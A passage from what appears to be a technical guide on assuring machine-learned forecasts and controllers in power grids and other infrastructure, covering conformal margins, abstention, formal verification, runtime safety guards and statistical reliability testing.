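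Any of these updates is harder for the line function because its own shifts lower the recorded loads, just as the operators' shifts did in the training archive. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the true error for the half-hours that looked dangerous until they reconstruct what the loads would have been without the shifts.

### Margins on several lines

A generation shift changes the flow on many lines, and a 90 percent interval for each line does not give 90 percent coverage of all the lines together. Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) tested this in *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, using a simulated grid with 120 lines and transformers. Separate 90 percent margins held 85.7 percent of the time on the average line, but they held on every line at once in only 5.3 percent of the test cases.

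A *joint margin* covers all lines at once. For each past case, engineers divide every line's deviation by that line's typical deviation and keep the largest ratio. They then apply conformal prediction to those ratios. The joint margins held on all lines in 87.1 percent of cases, but some were so wide that they took up much of a line's capacity. When that happens, there may be no generation schedule that satisfies every margin.

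Balaraman and colleagues therefore used the separate margins to adjust the schedule in advance. This worked much better than one would expect from the 5.3 percent. Most lines had spare capacity, so a flow outside its margin usually stayed within the line's limit. The worst overload fell from about 15 percent above the limit to less than 0.3 percent, and all lines stayed within their limits in 131 of 132 test cases. Operating costs rose by 1.46 percent on average and 7.79 percent at most.

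The test was fairly easy because all the cases came from sunny hours in a single July. There were 12 cases per day, so the 120 calibration cases cover only ten days, which may partly explain why the separate margins fell short of 90 percent.

### Abstention and the cost of the fallback

When an interval is too wide to be useful, the function can *abstain*, which means it ignores the forecast and hands over to the fallback. Unfamiliar inputs can trigger the same handover. Abstaining is safer only if the fallback performs better on the cases it receives.

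Suppose the function hands over to operators whenever the interval is wider than 100 MW. This happens in 500 half-hours a year, mostly in storms, and those half-hours include 12 of the year's 40 overloads. The network misses 1 percent of the other 28, or 0.28 a year. It would have missed 20 percent of the difficult 12, or 2.4. If the operators miss one in four of those 12, they miss three, and abstaining raises the total from about 2.7 missed overloads a year to 3.3. To keep the total within the forecast's budget of two, the operators could miss no more than one in seven of the 12.

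The function could instead shift generation whenever its prediction is uncertain. This would catch all 12 overloads but add 488 needless shifts. At a rate of one overload per 1,000 shifts, these would cause about 0.5 overloads a year on the neighbouring line. Systems that act this cautiously can end up using their fallback most of the time, as Zhang's learned controller did, on 75.8 percent of test days.

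Abstention also makes test results easy to misread. A supplier who counts only the half-hours in which the network gave an answer can truthfully report that it catches 99 percent of overloads, because that count leaves out the 12 hardest. An assessor should ask how many overloads the whole function misses, including the fallback.

The conformal guarantee applies to all half-hours together, so coverage may be higher or lower among those where the network doesn't abstain. The engineers should set the rule for abstaining first and then calibrate separately on the half-hours that remain.

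### Bounds for every input in a region

*Formal verification* proves a property for every input in a region, including untested inputs, whereas a test of 10,000 inputs cannot guarantee that the property holds for the next one.

A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose wind farms stand at both ends of a line, and the line carries more power when their outputs differ. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the two outputs, scaled from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units, each of which turns negative values into zero (a function called ReLU):

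h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

forecast = 470 + 20h₁ + 20h₂.

Engineers want to prove that the forecast never exceeds 500 MW. The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network, starting from the inputs. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so both differences lie between −1 and 1, and both hidden units lie between 0 and 1. The forecast therefore lies between 470 and 510 MW (470 + 20 + 20). This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 500 MW limit.

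The method does not account for the fact that the hidden units can never both be 1. An exact method does, by treating the two cases separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and the forecast is at most 490 MW. If x₂ is at least x₁, then h₁ is zero and the same limit applies. So 490 MW is the true maximum, and the property holds.

In a larger network, each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Engineers can describe all of them in a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input z between l and u and output h, a variable b is 0 or 1, and

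h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h to zero. A solver finds the exact worst case if it runs to completion, but that can take impractically long.

Faster methods use straight-line bounds instead of intervals. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applied to both hidden units, this gives

forecast ≤ 470 + 10(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 10(x₂ − x₁ + 1) = 490,

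because the inputs cancel. The straight lines happen to give the exact answer here. In larger networks they usually leave some slack, and tools such as αβ-CROWN then adjust the slopes and split the remaining cases until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

For the real line network, engineers could try to prove that the forecast never falls when the temperature drops on a winter evening, or that a 5 MW meter error never changes the forecast by more than 8 MW. Both proofs would be useful, and testing alone cannot establish either property. But the 35 MW margin would still be needed, because the actual load can differ between two half-hours with identical inputs.

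### Verified power-flow networks

Verification has advanced most on problems where the specification comes from physics. In *optimal power flow*, a grid operator looks for the cheapest generator settings that keep all voltages, lines and generators within their limits. A neural network can approximate the answer thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but the settings it produces may violate a limit.

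Guarantees for such networks date from 2020, when researchers used mixed-integer programs to find the worst violation a trained network could cause. This identified bad networks but did not improve them. Later attempts to include the calculation in training were too slow for large networks.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used fast straight-line bounds to penalise large worst-case violations during training, then checked the finished networks with αβ-CROWN. Their test grids had 57 to 793 buses. The largest network had three hidden layers of 250 units each. It is tiny compared with a language model, but its 750 units could in principle produce 2⁷⁵⁰ cases.

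With the penalty, the proven bound on how far a voltage could stray outside its permitted range on the 793-bus grid fell from 53 times the nominal voltage, which is physically meaningless, to 0.35 times. On the 57-bus grid, one network with the penalty provably never overloaded a line anywhere in the region.

For most operational constraints, Giraud and colleagues proved a limit on the size of a violation, not that violations cannot occur, though they describe this as verifying all the constraints. The proven limit for voltage is 35 percent of nominal outside the allowed range, which would be a serious failure. The worst violation in 5,000 test cases was 5 percent. The true worst case lies between these figures, and the search stopped at its 300-second time limit before it could narrow the gap. An assessor can rely on the 35 percent limit but cannot treat the 5 percent as a bound.

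### Doubt about the assumptions of a proof

Even a complete proof applies only within the region it covers, and it depends on the specification and the plant model being correct. Giraud and colleagues proved their bounds for loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal, so the bounds do not apply on an evening when demand reaches a record 103 percent. A narrower region gives tighter bounds but excludes more evenings. The specification may be wrong, for instance if it uses a line's winter limit of 500 MW in July, when hot wires can safely carry less. The plant model may also be wrong. Its power-flow equations assume that particular lines are in service, so a proof for that layout may not hold after one of them trips.

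Engineers can check some of these assumptions directly while the system runs but can only estimate whether others hold. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose *confidence composition*. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. They then build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and calibrate it on past data. Finally, they combine these estimates into a single probability that the proof applies.

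Suppose a proof about the line network requires meter errors below 5 MW and every neighbouring line in service. The monitors give these conditions probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. If the conditions are independent, both hold with a probability of 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.951. An assessor who doubts that they are independent can add the two chances of failure, 0.03 and 0.02, and conclude that both hold with a probability of at least 0.95, so the independence assumption hardly matters when the probabilities are this high.

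Dependence between failures matters far more when safety needs only one of two conditions to hold. If two meters are each right with a probability of 0.97 and fail independently, at least one is right with a probability of 0.9991. If they always fail together because they share a transformer, that probability is only 0.97, and the chance that neither is right rises from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 33.

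When an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the plant, but the plant may still be safe. The combined figure is therefore a cautious estimate of safety, provided the monitors' probabilities are not too high, which in practice they sometimes are. Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, with two assumptions each. Multiplying the probabilities distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones better than either monitor alone, but in the worst bin it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car, and it made the average calibration worse in both. A figure with errors that large can still help to decide when to hand over to the fallback, but it is much too rough for a budget that allows the forecast only 0.05.

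## Check whether a proposed action is admissible

Suppose the network forecasts 470 MW for 18:00, with an interval that reaches up to 505 MW. The line can carry only 500 MW, so the function proposes to move 60 MW of output from one power station to another. Before the order goes out, a guard checks whether the shift would break a limit somewhere. The check uses the state of the plant, the proposed action and a list of limits. It doesn't depend on how the network produced its forecast, so the guard is much easier to assure than the network.

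### The admissible range on two lines

Call the invented line A. For this pair of power stations, moving x MW lowers the load on line A by 0.4x and raises the load on a neighbouring line B by 0.3x. Other pairs of stations would have other factors. Line B would carry 290 MW without the shift, and its limit is 300 MW. Both lines stay within their limits if

505 − 0.4x ≤ 500 and 290 + 0.3x ≤ 300.

Line A therefore needs a shift of at least 12.5 MW, and line B allows at most 33.3 MW. The proposed 60 MW shift would lower line A to 481 MW but raise line B to 308 MW, so the guard must refuse or reduce it.

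If line B really carries 298 MW, it has room for a shift of only 6.7 MW, but line A still needs a shift of 12.5 MW. No shift between these two stations is therefore admissible, and a better forecast would not change that. The fallback must act instead. Operators might use a different pair of stations, and if they fail, the relay will disconnect a station once line A passes 500 MW. The guard must be able to report that no admissible action exists, and this report should trigger an alarm.

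### Guard architectures in clause 10.2

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, describes two ways to build such a guard. (It also covers voting among several learned models.)

One option is to switch to a backup designed without AI. The backup can be a simpler controller or a switch that turns the power off. A monitor triggers the change when it detects an abnormal input, an abnormal output or unusual activity inside the model. Engineers may use machine learning for the monitor too, but they have to justify how independent it is of the model it checks.

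The other is to restrict the model to a safe set of actions, which engineers either fix in advance or recalculate as conditions change. For the two lines, the safe set is every shift from 12.5 to 33.3 MW. According to the text, simple limits can restrict a model so much that it behaves like the limiter. If the guard on line A allowed only shifts of 12.5 to 13 MW, the company could replace the network with a fixed rule and lose almost nothing.

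A safety case needs more than a check on the action. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide the monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and add recovery actions. On line A, the three guards might check that the weather is within the operating envelope, that the meters and computers work, and that the proposed shift is admissible.

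### Simplex and run-time assurance in aviation

Switching to a backup predates today's learned models. In what control engineers call the *Simplex architecture*, an unverified primary controller runs the plant, a monitor detects approaching violations, and decision logic switches control to a verified backup when necessary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites a 1998 conference paper that used this architecture to upgrade control systems safely while they ran.

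Aviation engineers call the wider family of such designs *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the primary controller was human. A student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

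For a practical reason, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Given the count of false alarms, the operators of line A might do the same. The standards body ASTM has since published F3269, which covers run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft.

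According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the guard does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when that controller changes. This would help the grid company a great deal whenever it retrains the network, and it could also help with equipment from outside suppliers. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify every manufacturer's controller individually, and that manufacturers may not want to share their algorithms. A guard avoids most of that problem, although the roadmap lists as an open question what information the guard would still need from the supplier.

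The company would have to assure a more complicated fallback than the F-16 system's. That system relies on one recovery manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training, but no single generation shift relieves line A in every state of the grid.

### Limits on the output and plants with inertia

A fixed limit on the model's output is the simplest guard, but it does not account for the state of the plant. For example, a rule that a pump may raise the water level in a tank by at most half a metre per step is harmless when the tank is half full but allows an overflow when the water is 10 cm from the top.

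Inertia makes this worse because the plant does not respond at once. Suppose a train travels at 20 m/s towards the end of a track, and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second. It needs 20²/2, or 200 metres, to stop. If it is 150 metres from the end, every command within the brakes' range passes an output limit, yet none can prevent a collision. The train has broken no rule about position so far, but it is already lost. The highest safe speed at distance d with braking a is

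v = √(2ad),

or about 17.3 m/s at 150 metres. A guard has to keep the train within this smaller set of states, from which it can still stop. Engineers call such a set *invariant* if some permitted action always keeps the plant inside it.

A *control barrier function* h measures how far the plant is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside and zero at the edge. In discrete time, the guard accepts an action only if

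h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining distance one step may use up.

For a water tank with a limit of 10 metres, h can be 10 minus the level. At 9 metres, h is 1. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 0.8 after the next step, so the level may rise to at most 9.2 metres. If the level rises to the limit at each step, the next limits are 9.36 and 9.49 metres, and later ones approach 10 without exceeding it. With γ = 1, the level could rise to 10 metres in a single step.

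Suppose the tank has a floor area of 500 m² and the town draws 60 m³ per step. A rise of 0.2 metres takes 100 m³, so the pump may deliver up to 160 m³ in that step. If a learned controller outputs 250 m³, which would bring the level to 9.38 metres, the guard can reduce this to 160 m³.

Choosing h is the difficult part. Suppose the inlet pipe is long, and the water already in it raises the level by another 0.3 metres after the pump stops. If the level is 9.75 metres on a night when the town draws no water, the condition allows it to rise only to 9.8 metres. The water in the pipe will bring it to 10.05 metres even if the pump stops immediately, so no action satisfies the condition. The engineers should also have subtracted the water still in the pipe when they defined h. An assessor should therefore ask for proof that, in every state in the safe set, at least one available action meets the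 condition.

A small γ keeps the plant far from its limit but makes the guard interfere often. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixed, hand-tuned values often make a guard too conservative for the controller it protects.

Much of the research uses a continuous-time version of the condition, which engineers cannot copy unchanged into a slow control system. *CBF-RL* (2025) proves that this version also holds for discrete steps if the steps are short enough, typically 0.01 seconds or less in its robot simulations. A waterworks that sets its pumps every ten minutes needs the discrete-time version.

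### Rejecting, trimming and switching

On lines A and B, the possible responses to the 60 MW proposal lead to quite different results.

| Response | Shift | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the proposal | 60 MW | 481 MW | 308 MW, overloaded |
| Reject it and do nothing | 0 MW | 505 MW, overloaded | 290 MW |
| Trim it to the nearest admissible shift | 33.3 MW | 491.7 MW | 300 MW |
| Switch to a rule that takes the middle of the range | 22.9 MW | 495.8 MW | 296.9 MW |

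Rejecting a proposed action is safe only if taking no action is safe. Rejection therefore suits a model that proposes optional ways to save money, such as running a pump when electricity is cheap, but not a model that has to prevent an overload.

Trimming keeps as much of the model's proposal as the limits allow. It solves

minimise (x − 60)² subject to 12.5 ≤ x ≤ 33.3.

*CommonPower* (2024), a software framework for controlling smart grids, calls this *action projection* and uses *action replacement* for substituting a different safe action. The ideal version, defined in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), changes an action only if it would take the plant out of the largest possible safe set. But a trimmed action usually ends up exactly on a limit. Here line B has no spare capacity, so it would be overloaded if its actual load were 1 MW higher than estimated.

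A backup rule can aim for the middle of the range, and operators can learn what it will do. But switching to it causes an abrupt change and loses whatever the model was doing well. For the line, trimming proposals to limits that include a margin seems the better first response. A 60 MW proposal against a ceiling of 33.3 MW may also mean that the model's estimate of the grid's state is wrong. If the guard has to trim heavily several times in a row, it should switch to the backup rule.

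### Experiments on grids, tanks and buildings

Experiments on simulated grids give good reasons to use a guard. Several use *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), every method tested on a transmission operator's task overloaded lines. PPO, a widely used method, did so in about 36 percent of steps, and its overloads became more frequent during training even as its costs fell.

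Adding the limits to the training does not reliably solve this. In *RL2Grid* (2025), controllers trained with explicit constraints violated them more severely than ordinary controllers did. In the tests in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), by contrast, a constrained controller was safe in every trial and had a lower cost than guarded ones. Neither result would let an assessor leave out the guard, because infrastructure usually has to meet the limits at every step and not only on average, a requirement that *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls hard safety.

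Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a guard on a small simulated grid after forced line outages. The guard simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit. The guard increased the average time the controller kept the grid running from 50 to 158 of 200 steps, but the average peak loading was still 114 percent. Doing nothing is a poor fallback when an outage has already overloaded a line, which may explain why loading still exceeded the guard's limit.

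A better controller with the same guard lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 85 percent. The guard intervened only once in four runs, so this result is mostly due to the controller. On a larger grid, even the unguarded controller completed every step. These numbers are weak evidence because the stress test had only 20 runs and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

The best data on water come from a laboratory benchmark, a simulated set of four connected tanks. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that modify unsafe actions, testing them on the tanks and on a cart that balances a pole, a standard problem in control engineering. The table shows a demanding test of each system. Computing load is the number of arithmetic operations per decision for the tanks.

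| Filter | Tanks: steps outside limits | Cart: steps outside limits | Computing load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 23.3% | none |
| Optimisation with a model of the plant | 0% | 68.1% | 2,570,000 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0% | 0% | 86,700 |
| Learned optimisation | 0% | 0% | 21,500 |

On the cart, safety was much worse with the model-based filter than without it. The filter used a linear approximation of the cart, while the simulated cart was nonlinear. Yin and colleagues also blame the filter's short planning horizon, because it made the smallest correction that worked for the next few steps and gradually steered the cart into states from which it could not recover. In a harder test, the filter found no permitted action.

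The learned optimisation had no violations in any test, but using it as a guard would put a second learned model into the safety function. Yin and colleagues offer a way to certify it, but their method covers only linear systems and assumes that the calculation runs until it converges. The absence of violations for the cart has therefore been shown in tests but not proved.

Guards also reduce performance. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), a learned controller heated a simulated building for a month while receiving grid requests to adjust its consumption. Only the version with a safety filter was certain to comply. The filter increased energy use from 63.7 to 69.0 kWh and raised the cost by about 7 percent, from 18.1 to 19.4 Swiss francs. A conventional controller cost 40.8 francs, so the filtered version kept most of the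 saving.

A guard that is too strict can reject nearly everything the model proposes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) tested learned controllers for machines, including a vehicle and a robot arm. The controllers broke limits in 0.6 to 7 percent of runs without a filter and in none with one. But a strict version of the filter accepted only 4.4 percent of the proposals from the arm's controller. Loosening the filter's test of whether a proposal improved on the existing plan raised this to 97.1 percent, still without violations.

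Trimming an action normally means solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The computing time hardly matters for the invented line, which has half an hour between decisions, but it matters for power electronics and other equipment that reacts within milliseconds. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that gives the answer directly.

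A learned controller can also do well without a guard. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 14 gates between the North Sea and Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark, which people now operate by hand. In simulation it met the safety requirements, including a fjord level between 0 and 25 cm above the reference height, and a baseline controller did not. But the requirements appeared only in its reward, so nothing would stop it from opening a gate at a dangerous moment that the simulations did not include. With a single comparison, a guard could enforce the rule that the gates stay closed when the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre, because the force could permanently damage them.

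### Missing constraints and the FAME monitor

A guard enforces only the limits someone gave it. Suppose the shift also raises the flow on a third line, C, by 0.2x, and line C already carries 195 of its permitted 200 MW. The trimmed shift of 33.3 MW would raise that flow to 201.7 MW, but a guard that checks only lines A and B would approve it.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, ran into this problem with FAME, a method for building monitors. Engineers write safety rules in a formal notation that includes times and magnitudes, and software turns each rule into a small program that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a simulated car, using a rule that required the detector to find any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of video frames.

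In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the requirement 31 times without any outward sign. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time. In both misses, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

Yang and Wang reply that engineers can add a rule after each such discovery. They propose a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is a reasonable test in a simulator, where the pedestrians' locations are known, but a monitor on the road would need a second source of information, such as radar, to apply it.

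The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, which would mean about 630 false alarms a year on the invented line. They suggest FAME for infrastructure only as a concept. Their suggestion includes a rule that the energy leaving a point in the grid must not exceed the energy entering it plus any change in storage. The rule is sound, but the 60 MW shift would satisfy it and still overload line B.

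Grid engineers can avoid some omissions by using a network model to calculate the flow on every line, not only the lines they expect to matter, and by repeating the calculation with each line out of service in turn. Test reports should show what the guard leaves out. For example, *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports violations of any limit separately from violations of the limits its filter protects.

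### Wrong states and late interventions

If the guard estimates that line B carries 290 MW when it really carries 298 MW, it will approve a shift of 33.3 MW and overload the line by 8 MW. Designers add margins to allow for such errors, but a margin narrows the range of admissible shifts. With 5 MW held back on line B, only shifts between 12.5 and 16.7 MW are admissible. With a margin above 6.25 MW, no shift is admissible and the guard always calls the fallback. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) proposes a filter for antibody production that learns its margin from experience, but it assumes without proof that the filtered process stays stable.

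As a further defence, Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise a broken navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot still has control when Auto GCAS is inactive, but on the line, a guard that shut itself off would leave the network unchecked. The guard's failure should therefore also suspend the network and hand control to the operators.

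Guards can also act too late, partly because designers want to avoid false alarms. Pilots consider an Auto GCAS recovery a nuisance if they would have pulled up themselves a moment later, so the designers aimed to start it with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Power stations respond far more slowly. Suppose the load on line A is rising by 1.5 MW a minute and has reached 500 MW when the order goes out. The stations need 12 minutes to complete the 33.3 MW shift, which takes 13.3 MW off the line. The load would otherwise grow by 18 MW in that time, so the line ends up at about 505 MW.

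The usual remedy is to look further ahead. A *predictive safety filter* simulates several steps and accepts an action only if the plant stays within its limits and ends in a state from which it can remain safe. Malik's guard looked only one step ahead, and he gives delayed overloads as a reason to extend it. But a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and to errors in the plant model, so a horizon of several hours is not necessarily safer than one of 30 minutes.

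### Repeated switching and fallbacks out of reach

Suppose the fallback brings line A down to 499 MW, the guard returns control to the network's function, and the function undoes the shift. The overload then returns and triggers the fallback again. Such *chattering* wears out equipment and confuses operators.

Designers can set separate thresholds so that, for example, the fallback takes over at 500 MW and hands back control only below 480 MW. They can also *latch* the fallback, so that it keeps control until an operator releases it. They can require a minimum time between changes, but this can create another hazard. If a pump must run for three steps once it starts, and each step raises the water level by 0.15 metres, starting it at 9.7 metres raises the level to 10.15 metres and the tank overflows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) avoids this in a similar tank by calculating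 the safe actions from the level and timing requirements together.

Trimming avoids abrupt switches, but Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can make a stable plant cycle endlessly or get stuck in an unwanted state, as the controller keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps holding it back. For linear systems, they reduce this problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. For one kind of grid inverter, *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that the filter eventually stops intervening, under stated assumptions.

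A fallback can also be unavailable when the guard tries to use it. Suppose the operators' emergency plan for line A depends on a hydroelectric station with 40 MW to spare. If the network's function uses those 40 MW for an ordinary shift, the action may be admissible on every line and still leave no fallback if the forecast is wrong.

The reply is to check the fallback before accepting each action. Hobbs and colleagues give the procedure:

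1. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. Accept the action if the plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state that the fallback can hold indefinitely.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback now.

The fallback is still available at step 4 because the guard checked it before accepting the previous action. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that this kind of checking removes the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check.

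That argument depends on the plant behaving as the simulation predicted. If the hydroelectric station trips a minute after the check, the saved plan will no longer work. The guard could test each plan against a list of such failures, but that would take more computing.

Engineers can instead calculate the safe states in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that calculating them while the system runs takes a lot of computation, while fixed sets make the guard more cautious than it needs to be. Both problems can be limited in some plants. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) derived switching rules for a small local grid with a neural controller that took little computation and, by their account, were not overly conservative.

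### Actions that are admissible but wrong

Checking an action against limits cannot establish whether it is a good idea. Suppose line A will in fact carry only 470 MW at 18:00. Shifting 33 MW to line B would break no limit, so the guard would allow it, even though the shift would cost money and use capacity on line B unnecessarily.

A missed overload is more serious, because the function then proposes no shift for the guard to check. Designers can make the guard treat "do nothing" as an action and test it every half hour, but the test will miss the same overload if it uses the network's forecast.

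The guard could instead add the largest half-hourly rise on record to the present load. If that rise is 45 MW, the guard would call for a shift whenever line A carries more than 455 MW. It would catch a rise from 470 to 515 MW that the network had missed, but it would also act on many evenings when no overload was coming, which would leave the company little reason to use a network.

Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. On the line, the guard can therefore justify a looser limit on harmful shifts, but the forecast must still lead to action on 95 percent of overloads.

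## Estimate the probability of failure from tests

The company has allowed the line function a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1, and the forecast may use 0.05 of that. *Statistical testing* can check whether such limits are met. Engineers test the function on demands like those in real use, count the failures and calculate how high the pfd could still be. Ordinary testing aims to find faults and repair them, so testers choose the inputs most likely to cause failures. The share of those tests that fail is therefore a poor guide to how often the function will fail in service.

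### From a test record to a bound

The engineers first have to define failure. For this test, the function fails whenever it does not prevent a coming overload, whatever the cause. Needless shifts have their own limit, so the engineers count them separately.

The tests must then follow the operational profile, and the simplest way to achieve this is to take the overloads as they come. Before anyone trusts the function, it can run in *shadow mode*, computing its orders without sending them while operators go on shifting generation by hand. (This tests the forecast and the decision, but not the power stations' response.)

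To judge each result, the engineers must estimate what the load would have been without the shift. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in driverless cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. The estimate depends on the engineers' model. Suppose the line carries 485 MW after a shift. If the shift removed 20 MW, the load would have reached 505 MW without it, and the engineers can count a success. If the shift removed only 12 MW, the load would have reached 497 MW, and there was no demand to count.

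The log must also distinguish missed overloads from needless shifts. Salako and Muhammad found that records without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

The last step is the inference. If the pfd is p and the demands are independent, the function passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the n at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

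(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed pfd | What it applies to | Failure-free demands needed | Time at 40 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The whole function | 29 | about 9 months |
| 0.05 | The forecast | 59 | about 18 months |
| 0.01 | The relay | 299 | about 7.5 years |
| 0.001 | Function and relay together | 2,995 | about 75 years |

After 29 successes, the company can claim a pfd below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This means that a function with a pfd of 0.1 or worse would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time, not that the pfd has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.1. The claim weakens quickly if the records are wrong. If nine of the 29 supposed overloads were never going to happen, a function with a pfd of 0.1 would pass the 20 real ones 12 percent of the time.

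A function that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. One with a pfd of 0.05, half the allowed maximum, gets through 29 demands without a miss only 23 percent of the time. The company could instead plan for 46 demands and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence, but it has to choose the rule before testing. If it plans for 29 demands and extends the test to 46 only after a miss, a function with a pfd of exactly 0.1 passes 7.2 percent of the time.

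### Very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would have to run for more than a million years to produce one expected failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

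Repairing the faults found during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates fell as testers removed bugs. They estimated that finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such progress slows. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, the testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

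An assessor who starts with no prior knowledge and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure can expect only an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failure. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions only over a period of about the same length.

These arguments apply to targets far stricter than the line function's. The function is permitted four misses a year, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability, and the company can test for that. If the company removed the relay and the function had to meet 0.001 alone, the company would need the 75 years of testing shown in the table.

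Simulation could shorten the testing. At a tenth of a second per demand, a computer could run 2,995 simulated overloads in five minutes. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at that speed, a system that gets one input a month could be shown to meet even the 10⁻⁹ target in 16 days. They warn that systems with such infrequent inputs usually need longer calculations, and that testers must also check whether each answer is correct.

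A bigger difficulty for the line is that the simulated overloads may not resemble real ones. Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of overload that makes up one in 200 real demands, and the function always misses it. The pfd is then at least 0.005, however many simulated demands the function passes. That is five times a target of 0.001 but only a twentieth of a target of 0.1, so simulation is much more convincing for a target of 0.1.

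Prior evidence, such as the supplier's record, also adds only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, an assessor with no other knowledge should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86 percent. A long failure-free test raises confidence further, but not dramatically. An assessor can claim a typical life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing only if they more or less believed that claim before the test.

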